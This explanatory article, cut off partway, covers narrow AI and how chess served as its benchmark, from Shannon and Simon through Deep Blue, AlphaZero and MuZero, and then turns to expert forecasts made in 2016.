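# Narrow AI, chess, and the forecast growth in AI's scope and autonomy

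## What is narrow AI, and why is chess its standard example?

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is a computer system that does one task, or a small family of tasks, that ordinarily requires human intelligence. Examples include programs that play chess, label photographs or flag fraudulent log-ins. For most of the history of AI, which got its name in 1956, practically every working system was narrow, and the best could beat any human at one task but were useless at others. That changed in the 2020s, when companies built single systems that handle many kinds of task and began to let them work for longer stretches without a person in charge. Governments and researchers had forecast part of this change around 2016, along with new risks. Judging such forecasts requires care because "more advanced AI" can mean a system that does its task better, one that does more tasks, or one that people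 supervise less.

There is no generally agreed definition of AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, gives a loose one (a computer system whose behaviour people commonly think of as requiring intelligence) and a stricter one (a system that solves complex problems rationally, or takes appropriate action towards its goals in whatever circumstances it meets). Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a computer derives a rule from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Developers choose a mathematical model with adjustable numbers, often many millions of them, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the model fits the examples. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple connected units. A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict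 text and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, or by acting in some other environment.

### Performance, scope and autonomy

The council sorted AI into two kinds. Narrow AI addresses specific application areas, and the council's examples were strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), was a "notional" future system whose behaviour would appear at least as intelligent as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council saw a "broad chasm" between the two. A footnote explained that narrow AI was a collection of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods, so it wasn't feasible to extend the solution to one problem into general intelligence. The council expected general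 AI to be at least decades away.

Today's language models fit neither category well. They do many tasks, such as translating, writing code and summarising reports, but people dispute whether any of them matches humans across the full range. A single system that can do many different kinds of task is usually called general-purpose AI.

A system's scope is the range of tasks it can do. The scope of AI can also mean the range of activities in which people use it, which can grow even when individual systems do no more than before. In 2016, AI was already in wide use through many systems that could each do only a few tasks. According to the council, narrow AI underpinned trip planning, shopping recommendations and ad targeting, and was finding uses in medical diagnosis, education and scientific research.

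Autonomy is a separate concept, which the council defined as the ability of a system to operate and adapt to changing circumstances with reduced or no human control. Its examples included cars, aircraft and automated financial trading. The council distinguished autonomy from automation, which occurs whenever a machine does work that a person might previously have done. A dishwasher, for example, automates work but can barely adapt to changing circumstances.

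*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", places AI systems on a grid of performance and scope. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with literate, fluent adults. Generality, the paper's word for scope, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. A general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may perform at a higher level on some of them.

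| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing tasks through an online marketplace |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | not yet achieved |
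| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | image generators such as DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein structure) | not yet achieved |

Morris and colleagues called the placings approximate, and the right-hand column describes the systems of 2023. The grid is mainly useful for showing that a program can reach the highest level of performance without becoming more general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for describing agents, reports the objection that the grid treats generality as binary. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered. The objection seems right,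 because the grid puts AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, in the same cell as Stockfish, which plays only chess.

The grid also leaves open which tasks count towards generality and what share of them a system must pass, so whether somebody calls a system "general" depends heavily on the tasks they have in mind. Morris and colleagues thought the share would be very high but probably short of 100 per cent, and they proposed no test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework from Google, still names a lack of empirical grounding as the obstacle, and offers a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a first step towards measurement.

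Morris and colleagues drew up a different scale for autonomy, which ranks ways of working with AI more than it ranks machines. It runs from no AI (level 0) through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as a fully autonomous agent (level 5). A search engine is a tool, a language model that summarises documents on request is a consultant, and a chess program that a player trains against is a collaborator. Better performance and wider scope make the higher levels workable, but people still choose the level and may keep it low for safety or teaching. Level 5 is more demanding than the council's definition because it assumes a system that acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when it should. A program that ran unattended and did damage would be autonomous by the council's definition but would not meet level 5.

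Four familiar kinds of system show how far the three properties can come apart.

| System | Performance | Scope | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (a program made only to choose chess moves) | better than every human player | one game | chooses every move alone, but only on the board |
| Driverless taxi | at or near the top of the human range, if it can drive wherever a person can | one task, driving | high, on open roads with nobody at the wheel |
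| Chatbot of 2023 | uneven: competent at short essays and simple code, weaker at mathematics and facts | wide | low, since it answers when somebody asks |
| Coding agent of 2026 | uneven, and dependent on the task | wide within software work, on top of a language model with a wider range | fairly high, with many steps between one human instruction and the next |

The self-driving taxi and the chess engine are both narrow AI, and both operate without human control. The engine adapts only to its opponent's moves, while the taxi has to respond to whatever happens in the street. Morris and colleagues expected a car that could drive itself under all conditions to count as level 4 or 5 narrow AI; a taxi that works only in certain districts does not qualify. A narrow scope therefore does not limit how autonomous a system can be. The 2023 chatbot, by contrast, had a wide scope but did nothing until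 somebody typed a question.

The coding agent is harder to classify. In 2023 Morris and colleagues listed code-generating models as consultants, at autonomy level 2. But a coding agent takes a bug report, reads the program, edits it, runs the tests and returns a fix, while a person gives guidance and checks the result. That looks more like their level 4, at which the AI drives the work. The agent also performs better than the chatbot, but the clearest difference is how much more work it does before a person checks it.

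### How chess became the test

People saw skill at chess as the mark of a mind long before computers existed. Crowds in the nineteenth century watched the Maelzel automaton, a supposed chess machine with a human master hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe argued that it must contain a person because it sometimes lost. He was right about the person, but his reasoning was wrong, since a machine that wins occasionally is much easier to build than one that always wins. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo built a genuine chess machine, but it could only play one endgame, forcing checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king.

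*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gave the problem of computer chess its modern form. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, conceded that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance", but he wanted a "wedge" for attacking more significant problems, such as the design of electrical filters and switching circuits, the routing of telephone calls, symbolic mathematics, translation, military decisions, the orchestration of a melody and logical deduction. He thought these problems all dealt with things other than numbers, required something like judgement as well as trial and error, and had answers that varied in quality rather than being simply right or wrong.

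Shannon considered chess the ideal place to start for four reasons. Its rules define the permitted moves and the final goal exactly. It is neither trivial nor too hard to solve satisfactorily. Its separate pieces, squares and turns suit a digital machine. Finally, people generally believed that good chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow their definition of thinking.

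The first three reasons make chess convenient, and only the last makes it a test of intelligence. But it tests for intelligence in general only if whatever solves chess also helps with translation and the other items on Shannon's list.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, were confident that progress on simpler problems would carry over to harder ones. In a lecture that Simon delivered in 1957, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, they distinguished well-structured problems, which a known procedure can solve, from ill-structured ones, where the goal is vague or no procedure exists. Most of an executive's important decisions are ill-structured. Simon and Newell held that researchers were now uncovering how people solve such problems, and that computers could learn to do the same. They predicted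 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. They added that the range of problems machines could handle would "in a visible future" be as wide as the range of the human mind.

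The chess prediction was supposed to come true by 1967 but did so in 1997, forty years after it was made. The National Science and Technology Council cited it as an example of the field's long record of excessive optimism. Simon disagreed. In an email exchange with a computer scientist (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again. That is generous about the timing, since the chess prediction, the only one whose fulfilment nobody could dispute, took four times as long as he had forecast.

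Some later forecasts were closer. At the 1982 North American championship for chess programs, predictions of when a computer would first become champion ranged from five years to never, and the most common was around 2000. These forecasters had years of tournament results to go on, which Simon and Newell had lacked.

The best-known description of chess's role in AI compares it to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly used in genetics laboratories. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, made the comparison famous, though in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989) he credited it to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Kronrod had probably used it around 1966 to defend himself against physicists who resented the computer time he spent on chess. Geneticists study fruit flies to learn things that hold for other animals too, and they choose fruit flies because a generation takes two weeks, thousands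 fit in a bottle and the food is cheap. Chess was supposed to serve AI in the same way.

In 1989 McCarthy argued that computer chess had not produced the science he wanted. He complained that the people who built chess programs were mostly sportsmen or businessmen with little reason to publish how their programs worked. To show what was missing, he used an endgame position from a 1974 doctoral thesis. On the morning of his talk, he asked competitors at the world computer chess championship to give the position to their programs, which all solved it in three to twenty seconds by examining great numbers of moves. A person solves it by planning to walk the king around the pawns and take one from behind, because the opponent cannot safely interfere. The plan is no harder to find if the king starts several squares further away. Although the programs were winning without a theory of this kind of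 reasoning, McCarthy wanted one because it might apply outside chess.

### Elo ratings and the match of 1997

Chess offered researchers one more convenience, a precise scale of performance. The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the expected score when the players meet. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A has the rating R_A and B has R_B, then A's expected score per game is

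1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Suppose A is rated 2,800 and B is rated 2,600. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316, so A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. Over a hundred games, A should score about 76 points from wins and draws combined. If A does better than that, A's rating rises and B's falls.

The rating scale makes the progress of chess programs easy to follow. In the forty years before the late 1990s, the best machines gained roughly 40 points a year and the best humans about 2. A 40-point advantage is small, giving an expected score of 0.56 against the previous year's machine. Over forty years, however, these gains add up to 1,600 points, and with a gap that large the weaker side can expect to score about one point in ten thousand games.

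Elo ratings are comparable only among players who meet each other, directly or through common opponents. The international chess federation no longer accepts results between humans and computers for its rating lists, and engines' ratings come from games among engines, so an engine's 3,300 and a grandmaster's 2,800 are not strictly on the same scale. The ratings also measure only performance at chess, so an engine can gain a thousand points without being able to play any other game.

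Garry Kasparov, the world champion, easily beat IBM's chess machine, then called Deep Thought, in 1989. The IBM team spent the next seven years preparing for a rematch (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). In Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the opening game, the first that a reigning champion had lost to a computer at normal tournament speed, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat him 3½–2½. The result surprised specialists too. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that only a year earlier he had told his students in an introductory AI course that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans.

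### From test of intelligence to example of narrowness

McDermott also remarked on how many people were rushing to explain that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI. Researchers raised similar questions in the papers of an AAAI workshop, *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), which include "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and another that, judging by its title, argues that chess is not tough enough. McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997) described the win as the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and as a major sporting event.

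This reaction is called the AI effect. Once a machine can do a task, people stop counting the task as a sign of intelligence. A popular formulation is that AI is whatever nobody has done yet. What happened to chess also happened to machine reading of printed text, which went from a central research problem to an ordinary feature of office software. The National Science and Technology Council observed that a problem that seems to require AI before it is solved becomes "routine data processing" once the solution is well known. Shannon had foreseen the choice in 1950, and most people took his second option and narrowed what they meant by "thinking".

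Some critics call this moving the goalposts, and they have a point. If each success is dropped from the definition of AI, the field can never succeed. But people may also have had good reasons for changing their minds. Humans who play chess well can also use language, plan and learn other games, and until 1997 nobody had seen world-champion chess without those other abilities. Deep Blue showed that the skill could exist alone, which meant chess was a worse test of intelligence than it had seemed.

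Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, made this point the standard illustration of narrowness. Deep Blue became world champion at chess, they wrote, yet "it cannot even play checkers", let alone drive a car or make a scientific discovery. They acknowledged the AI effect, but replied that even those who complain of it agree that AI systems lacked something important, which was coming to be called generality. Checkers makes the example strong because it uses the same board as chess, is much simpler, and had been played by computers for decades. In 1957, Simon and Newell mentioned a program that played "a pretty fair game" of it. Deep Blue's builders would still have had to write new software for it to play checkers.

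This observation is a fact about scope and does not depend on anyone's definition of intelligence, whereas the question whether Deep Blue was "really" intelligent does. Further progress in performance did not change it. Within about two decades, as Kasparov noted, a chess app on a phone could be stronger than Deep Blue, but such an app is no better at checkers.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared systems of this kind with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a beaver cannot learn to build a hive by watching, while a human can learn to build both that way. They allowed that human intelligence may not be truly general, since people are better at some cognitive tasks than at others. They claimed only that it applies far more widely than that of any other animal. This makes generality a matter of degree, which does not fit well in a grid of two columns.

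A narrow AI can still act in ways its programmers did not script. Chess has far too many positions for Deep Blue's programmers to have stored a good move for each one. Even a stock of their own best moves would not have beaten Kasparov, since none of them played at his level. To build a machine that played better than they did, they had to give up the ability to predict each of its moves. They could be confident only that its moves would tend to lead towards a win, because it calculated the consequences of each move more accurately than they could.

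## How does a program master chess, and why did the skill not carry over?

The two main parts of a traditional chess program are a search that works through possible sequences of moves and an evaluation function that scores how good a position is. The search requires little chess knowledge beyond the legal moves, but the evaluation function consists almost entirely of chess knowledge, which is useless for checkers or booking a flight. Newer programs learn their own evaluation instead of getting it from programmers. This makes the method much easier to reuse, although the finished program still plays only the game it trained on.

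### Looking ahead: minimax and alpha-beta

In principle, a computer could play chess perfectly. The game involves no chance or hidden information, and its rules bring every game to an end, so with correct play each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A machine could find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Shannon calculated that this would take far too long. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and about 40 moves by each side, there are some 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked a million of them every second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Storing a move for every position is also impractical, because there are roughly 10^43 positions.

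A practical program therefore looks a few turns ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Shannon's sample evaluation function counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts Black's total from White's. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, one of White's pawns is weak, and White has 35 legal moves to Black's 30. The pieces give 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, the weak pawn subtracts 0.5 and the five extra moves add 0.5, so the position scores +1 for White.

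Shannon offered these weights only as an illustration, and he warned that the sum is meaningless in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White a queen ahead for one turn, so the search has to continue until the captures stop.

Minimax is the standard rule for combining the search with the evaluation. The program picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply. Suppose the program has three moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and the evaluation function gives the nine resulting positions the values below. Higher values are better for the program.

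| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value if the opponent replies best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The opponent will choose the lowest number, so A is worth 3, B 2 and C 1, and the program plays A. Move B could lead to a 9, the highest number in the table, but only if the opponent blunders. A deeper search works the same way from the last turn back to the first, taking the lowest value at the opponent's turns and the highest at the program's.

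Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. The program first values all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees it 3. The first reply to B is worth 2, so the opponent can hold B to 2 or less whatever the other replies are worth. The program therefore drops B without valuing the other two replies, the 8 and the 9. The first two replies to C are worth 4 and 7, so C could still be better than A, and the program has to value the third reply. That reply is worth 1, which rules C out after the program has valued seven of the nine positions.

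How much work the program saves depends on the order in which it looks at moves. If it had come to the reply worth 1 first, it would have dropped C at once and valued only five positions, the minimum for a tree of this size. That minimum comes from a formula by Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, which *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) takes as its starting point. With w moves available at each turn and an even number of turns d, a program must value at least 2w^(d/2) − 1 positions. Here w is 3 and d is 2, which gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

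A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. A program that searches eight turns ahead, four for each player, must therefore examine 35^8 positions, or about 2.3 trillion. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning cuts that to 2 × 35^4 − 1, or about 3 million. Good pruning lets a program search about twice as far ahead in the same time.

Real programs get fairly close to the best case because they try the most promising moves first. They search one turn ahead, then two, then three, and begin each round with the best moves from the round before. Plaat and colleagues tested this in strong programs for chess, Othello and checkers. In more than 90 per cent of the cases where a program could drop a line early, the first reply it tried was enough to do so, except near the bottom of the tree. Programs also save work by recognising positions they have already reached through a different order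 of moves. In chess, this cut the smallest possible nine-turn tree to about a quarter of its size.

All three of these programs used the same kind of search, but a different author had tuned each one for a single game. So the search method carried over from chess to other board games, but it was the part of computer chess that contained the least knowledge of chess.

Even the search method was poorly suited to Go, where a player typically has about 250 moves to choose from. In the best case, searching eight turns ahead requires examining nearly 8 billion positions in Go, compared with 3 million in chess. The programmers' reference page *Alpha Beta* quotes McCarthy's observation that chess programs rely on "the limited effective branching of the chess move tree" and that the ideas behind them are inadequate for Go.

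### Deep Blue: chess knowledge built into hardware

In *Deep Blue*, three of the computer's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), list five factors behind its defeat of Kasparov: a chess search engine on a single chip, a system that ran many searches in parallel, a strong emphasis on search extensions, a complex evaluation function, and a database of grandmasters' games. A search extension follows a forcing line, such as a series of checks, further than other lines.

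According to the design slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, the machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes of 16 chess chips each, 480 in all, and examined 200 million positions a second on average. At that speed, valuing every position eight turns ahead would take over three hours, while searching the smallest alpha-beta tree to that depth would take about 15 thousandths of a second. But speed alone allows only a limited depth. In three minutes the machine could examine 36 billion positions, which by Knuth and Moore's formula is enough to search twelve turns ahead at best.

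The chips also had to judge positions well. The designers cared less about a chip's speed than about how much chess knowledge it could hold. They wanted to include every evaluation term found in chess books, plus terms to address every known weakness of chess computers. They also left connections for extra reprogrammable hardware in case opponents discovered new weaknesses. People chose what the machine should look for in a position and how much each feature should count.

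Deep Blue's hardware explains Bostrom and Yudkowsky's remark about checkers. Its chess chips contained circuits that generated moves and circuits that scored positions, and neither could process a checkers position. An engineer could have run a checkers program on the supercomputer's ordinary processors, but the 480 chess chips that made the machine special would have sat idle.

### AlphaZero: learning the evaluation by self-play

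In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) gave DeepMind's AlphaZero the rules of each game, but no handwritten evaluation function, and let it learn the rest by playing against itself. Learning through self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions.

AlphaZero is built around a neural network that takes a position as input and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The other is a value v, the expected result of the game, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

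At first the network's adjustable numbers are random, so its play is random too. Before each move, AlphaZero runs several hundred short simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates. AlphaZero picks its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. It plays the game to the end, and the rules determine the result z.

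Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the value the network predicted. The second term shrinks as p(a), the network's probability for move a, gets closer to π(a), the probability the search gave that move. The third term keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large.

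The second term allows AlphaZero to improve without a teacher. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess. As the network learns to imitate the search, it gives the next search a better starting point, and that search produces better moves to imitate.

The simulations have to divide their effort between moves that look good and moves that they have hardly tried. At each position in a simulation, AlphaZero picks the move with the highest score on this rule:

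Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after the move, here on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's probability for the move, n is how many times the simulations have tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. C starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, according to the constants in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), the paper on AlphaZero's successor.

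Suppose a program has run 100 simulations from a position with two possible moves. The network gave the first move a probability of 0.9, and 96 simulations have tried it, with an average value of 0.60. Its score is 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 10/97, or about 0.72. The second move has a probability of 0.1, four tries and an average value of 0.50. Its score is 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.75. The next simulation tries the second move despite its lower average, because four tries give little evidence of its value. If the average is still 0.50 after that try, the move's score falls to about 0.71 and the search returns to the first move.

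AlphaZero's chess network trained for about nine hours and overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, after four. The short time is a little misleading, because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the training games and another 16 to train the network. In the matches that followed, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero examined fewer because it spent much more computation on each position than Stockfish, which used a fast, handwritten evaluation.

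Silver and colleagues used the same network design for chess, shogi and Go, with nearly identical settings, even though the design suits Go better. Go depends mostly on how neighbouring stones connect, and its rules are the same everywhere on the board. In chess, a queen can cross the board in one move, and a pawn has an extra option on its starting square. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, also used the fact that a Go board can be rotated or reflected without changing the game. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, which chess lacks, and still beat AlphaGo Zero in 61 per cent of their games.

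### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017 in a preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers objected almost at once. The blog Chess for All Ages (2018) reported four complaints from one discussion: Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions, the games were too fast, Stockfish had no library of opening moves, and it had no tables of solved endgames. The blogger was certain only of the first two.

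The most specific complaint was about time. Each program had exactly one minute per move, while most competitions give each player a total for the whole game. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, said that the result meant little under these conditions, in a statement Pineta reposted on the chess site Lichess (*Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*). Stockfish's programmers had worked hard to make it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported that a critic named Collados also found the choice of time control odd.

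The 2018 paper addressed most of these objections. In the main match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the computer world championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won by a wide margin against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening library, and it still came out ahead when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Critics had suspected, as chess24 put it, that Stockfish might have won under fair conditions. These results make that suspicion hard to maintain for the Stockfish of the time.

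The critics were right that conditions matter, though. AlphaZero scored 64 per cent in the first match and just over 57 per cent in the second, which correspond to Elo leads of about 100 and 50 points. The second match allowed more thinking time, which tends to produce more draws and may explain some of the drop, but the first match probably exaggerated the gap.

Stockfish and AlphaZero could not play on equal hardware, because Stockfish could not use AlphaZero's specialised chips. AlphaZero played on four of these chips, each of which ChessBase compared to a graphics card costing about $1,200. By that comparison, the machine that played the match was expensive but not unusual, although training had taken thousands of chips. ChessBase also noted that DeepMind had published only 210 of the 1,000 games.

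### MuZero: playing without the rulebook

AlphaZero's programmers still had to supply the rules, which AlphaZero used during its search to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise when a game had ended. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, replaced all three uses with a model it learned from experience.

One part of MuZero's network converts the position on the board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, along with any points the move would earn. A third part gives move probabilities and a value for each hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. Together, these parts let MuZero search several moves ahead without consulting the rules. During training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead in games it has already played, and the training procedure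 corrects its predictions of the moves, the value and any points. The hidden state need not look like a chessboard or contain enough information to reconstruct one.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same method also worked on 57 Atari video games, for which AlphaZero was not designed, and beat the previous best system on 42 of them. MuZero learned the rules it used for planning from practice games, in which software applied the actual rules without error and reported who had won. In an actual game, it still received a list of the legal moves in the current position.

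| System | Specific to chess | Reusable elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | the evaluation function, the chess chips, the database of grandmasters' games | minimax and alpha-beta, methods for dividing a search among many processors |
| AlphaZero | the supplied rules, the format for positions and moves, the trained network | training by self-play, the tree search, the network design and nearly all its settings |
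| MuZero | the format for positions and moves, the list of legal moves in the current position, the trained network | everything reusable in AlphaZero, and the method for learning what each move leads to |

MuZero has been applied outside games at least once. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work by Mandhane and colleagues, who used it for rate control in video compression, which means deciding how much data to use for each part of a video. This practical problem still resembles a game because a computer can compress the same video repeatedly and measure the size and quality of each attempt.

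### What chess has and a business trip lacks

Planners like AlphaZero needed the rules or an accurate simulator, so Schrittwieser and colleagues listed robotics, industrial control and "intelligent assistants" among the uses they could not reach directly. A typical job for an assistant is arranging a business trip, such as getting a colleague to a two-day meeting in another city at a reasonable price and in a fit state to work. Four features of chess make it much easier for a computer than arranging such a trip.

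Chess is a game of complete information, meaning that both players see the whole board. The person arranging the trip doesn't know whether the cheap fare will last until the afternoon, whether the client is about to move the meeting, or whether the colleague would accept a flight at six in the morning. MuZero's method does not directly handle poker, where players' cards are hidden, but other programs have beaten professional poker players. A program can list every hand a poker opponent might hold, but nobody can list everything that might be going on in a client's office.

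The rules of chess stay the same from one game to the next, and they determine exactly which moves are possible. In business travel, fares, entry requirements and company policies change, sometimes between the search and the booking. The options are also open-ended. The best solution might be a train, a video call or asking the client to travel instead, and a program that chooses among flights will find none of these. MuZero can learn rules that nobody has given it, but it learned the rules of chess from a huge number of games in which they never changed.

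A chess program can try a move in simulation, see what follows and take it back. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions, almost 2.9 billion positions in all, counting repeats. Even the version of MuZero that DeepMind designed to need less experience used 200 million frames for each Atari game, equivalent to about 39 days of uninterrupted play. A program learning to plan travel could not book and cancel thousands of real trips to find out which ones go well. It could practise on a simulated travel market, but its plans would be only as good as the simulation. In Go, MuZero kept improving when given up to a hundred times as much search time per move as in training. In the Atari games, the gains were much smaller and stopped at about 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate learned model.

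The rules of chess give every finished game an unambiguous result, and AlphaZero's training depends on it. The trip has no such result. The cheapest flight may leave the colleague too tired to negotiate, and two sensible managers could disagree about whether saving £200 was worth it. A programmer can invent a score, perhaps the price plus £40 for each hour of travel, but the program will then ignore whatever the score leaves out. Individual chess moves vary in quality too, but the game still ends in a result that nobody disputes. The orchestrated melody on Shannon's list has no such result either.

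Of these four features, practice that was easy to repeat and a score that a computer could calculate probably did the most to make the games tractable. Every success described here, including the video compression, had both, and AlphaZero's kind of training cannot work without them. The other two features seem less important, since poker programs work without complete information and MuZero works without being given the rules.

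Parts of planning the trip do resemble chess. Once somebody has fixed the dates, the acceptable airports and how much an hour's delay matters, finding the best connection is a search problem, and computers are good at it. Planning programs of this kind were already used in logistics and chemical synthesis when MuZero appeared. But in each case people first have to decide what counts as a move and what counts as winning. People had settled both for chess centuries before anybody built a computer, but deciding them is a large part of planning the trip.

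### A general method is not a general system

When Silver presented AlphaZero to reporters in 2018, VentureBeat (2018) quoted him describing the aim as "a general-purpose learning system" that could teach itself many games. Whether AlphaZero was general depends on whether the name refers to the learning method, which combines self-play, network design and search, or to a particular trained network that the method produces to play a game.

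With almost no changes, AlphaZero's training method produced champions in chess, shogi and Go, but none of the trained systems could carry its skill over to another game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random numbers. The shogi network gained nothing from the chess network's nine hours of training and needed about twelve hours of its own, while the Go network needed thirteen days. A person who knows chess and takes up shogi already understands what it means to threaten a piece or protect a king, but AlphaZero had to learn these ideas again from the beginning.

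Morris and colleagues' grid puts AlphaZero in the same cell as Stockfish because each of AlphaZero's trained networks is as narrow as Stockfish. The two differ in how much human work a new game requires. To move a traditional engine from chess to another game, experts have to write and tune a new evaluation function, which can take years. To move AlphaZero, programmers write down the new rules and a format for the board, then pay for the computing time. This makes narrow systems much cheaper to produce, but it does not give any single system a second skill.

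## What did experts predict in 2016 for the next ten years, and what happened?

In 2016, a year before DeepMind announced AlphaZero, almost every AI system had a single skill, and experts mostly expected the next decade to bring many more such systems. They were right that machines would overtake people at one task after another. Researchers' forecasts of when AI would master particular tasks were slightly more accurate than always answering "fifty-fifty". AI learned to program and answer questions sooner than they expected, but progress on some games and household chores was slower.

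### What the White House expected

John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, gave the National Science and Technology Council's main forecast in their letter of 12 October 2016 introducing its report. They thought it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence comparable to humans' within 20 years, but expected machines to match and exceed people on "more and more tasks".

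The forecast about tasks extended a recent trend. In a well-known photo-labelling contest, the best program got 26 per cent wrong in 2011 and 3.5 per cent in 2015, while people got about 5 per cent wrong. Other skills lagged behind. Automatic translation had become usable only in the previous several years, and the council considered it "by no means fully fluent".

The doubt about general AI came from decades of attempts to reach it by expanding narrow systems, which had made "little headway". The council warned readers not to take success at one task as a sign of much broader ability. It also acknowledged that experts' predictions for the arrival of general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

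Little of the council's policy depended on this forecast. The council argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not fears of superintelligent machines were justified. In either case, it said, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and fund research on the longer-term ones.

The forecast of "more and more tasks" is almost impossible to get wrong because it has no date or number. A handful of new tasks in ten years would satisfy it. "Very unlikely" within 20 years has a date, but no probability and no test of whether a machine qualifies.

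### What Stanford's panel expected of 2030

AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) had come out a month earlier. AI100 is Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which plans to assemble a panel of experts every five years for at least a century. The computer scientist Peter Stone chaired the first panel, which had 17 members. The panel considered life in a typical North American city in 2030 and left out military uses.

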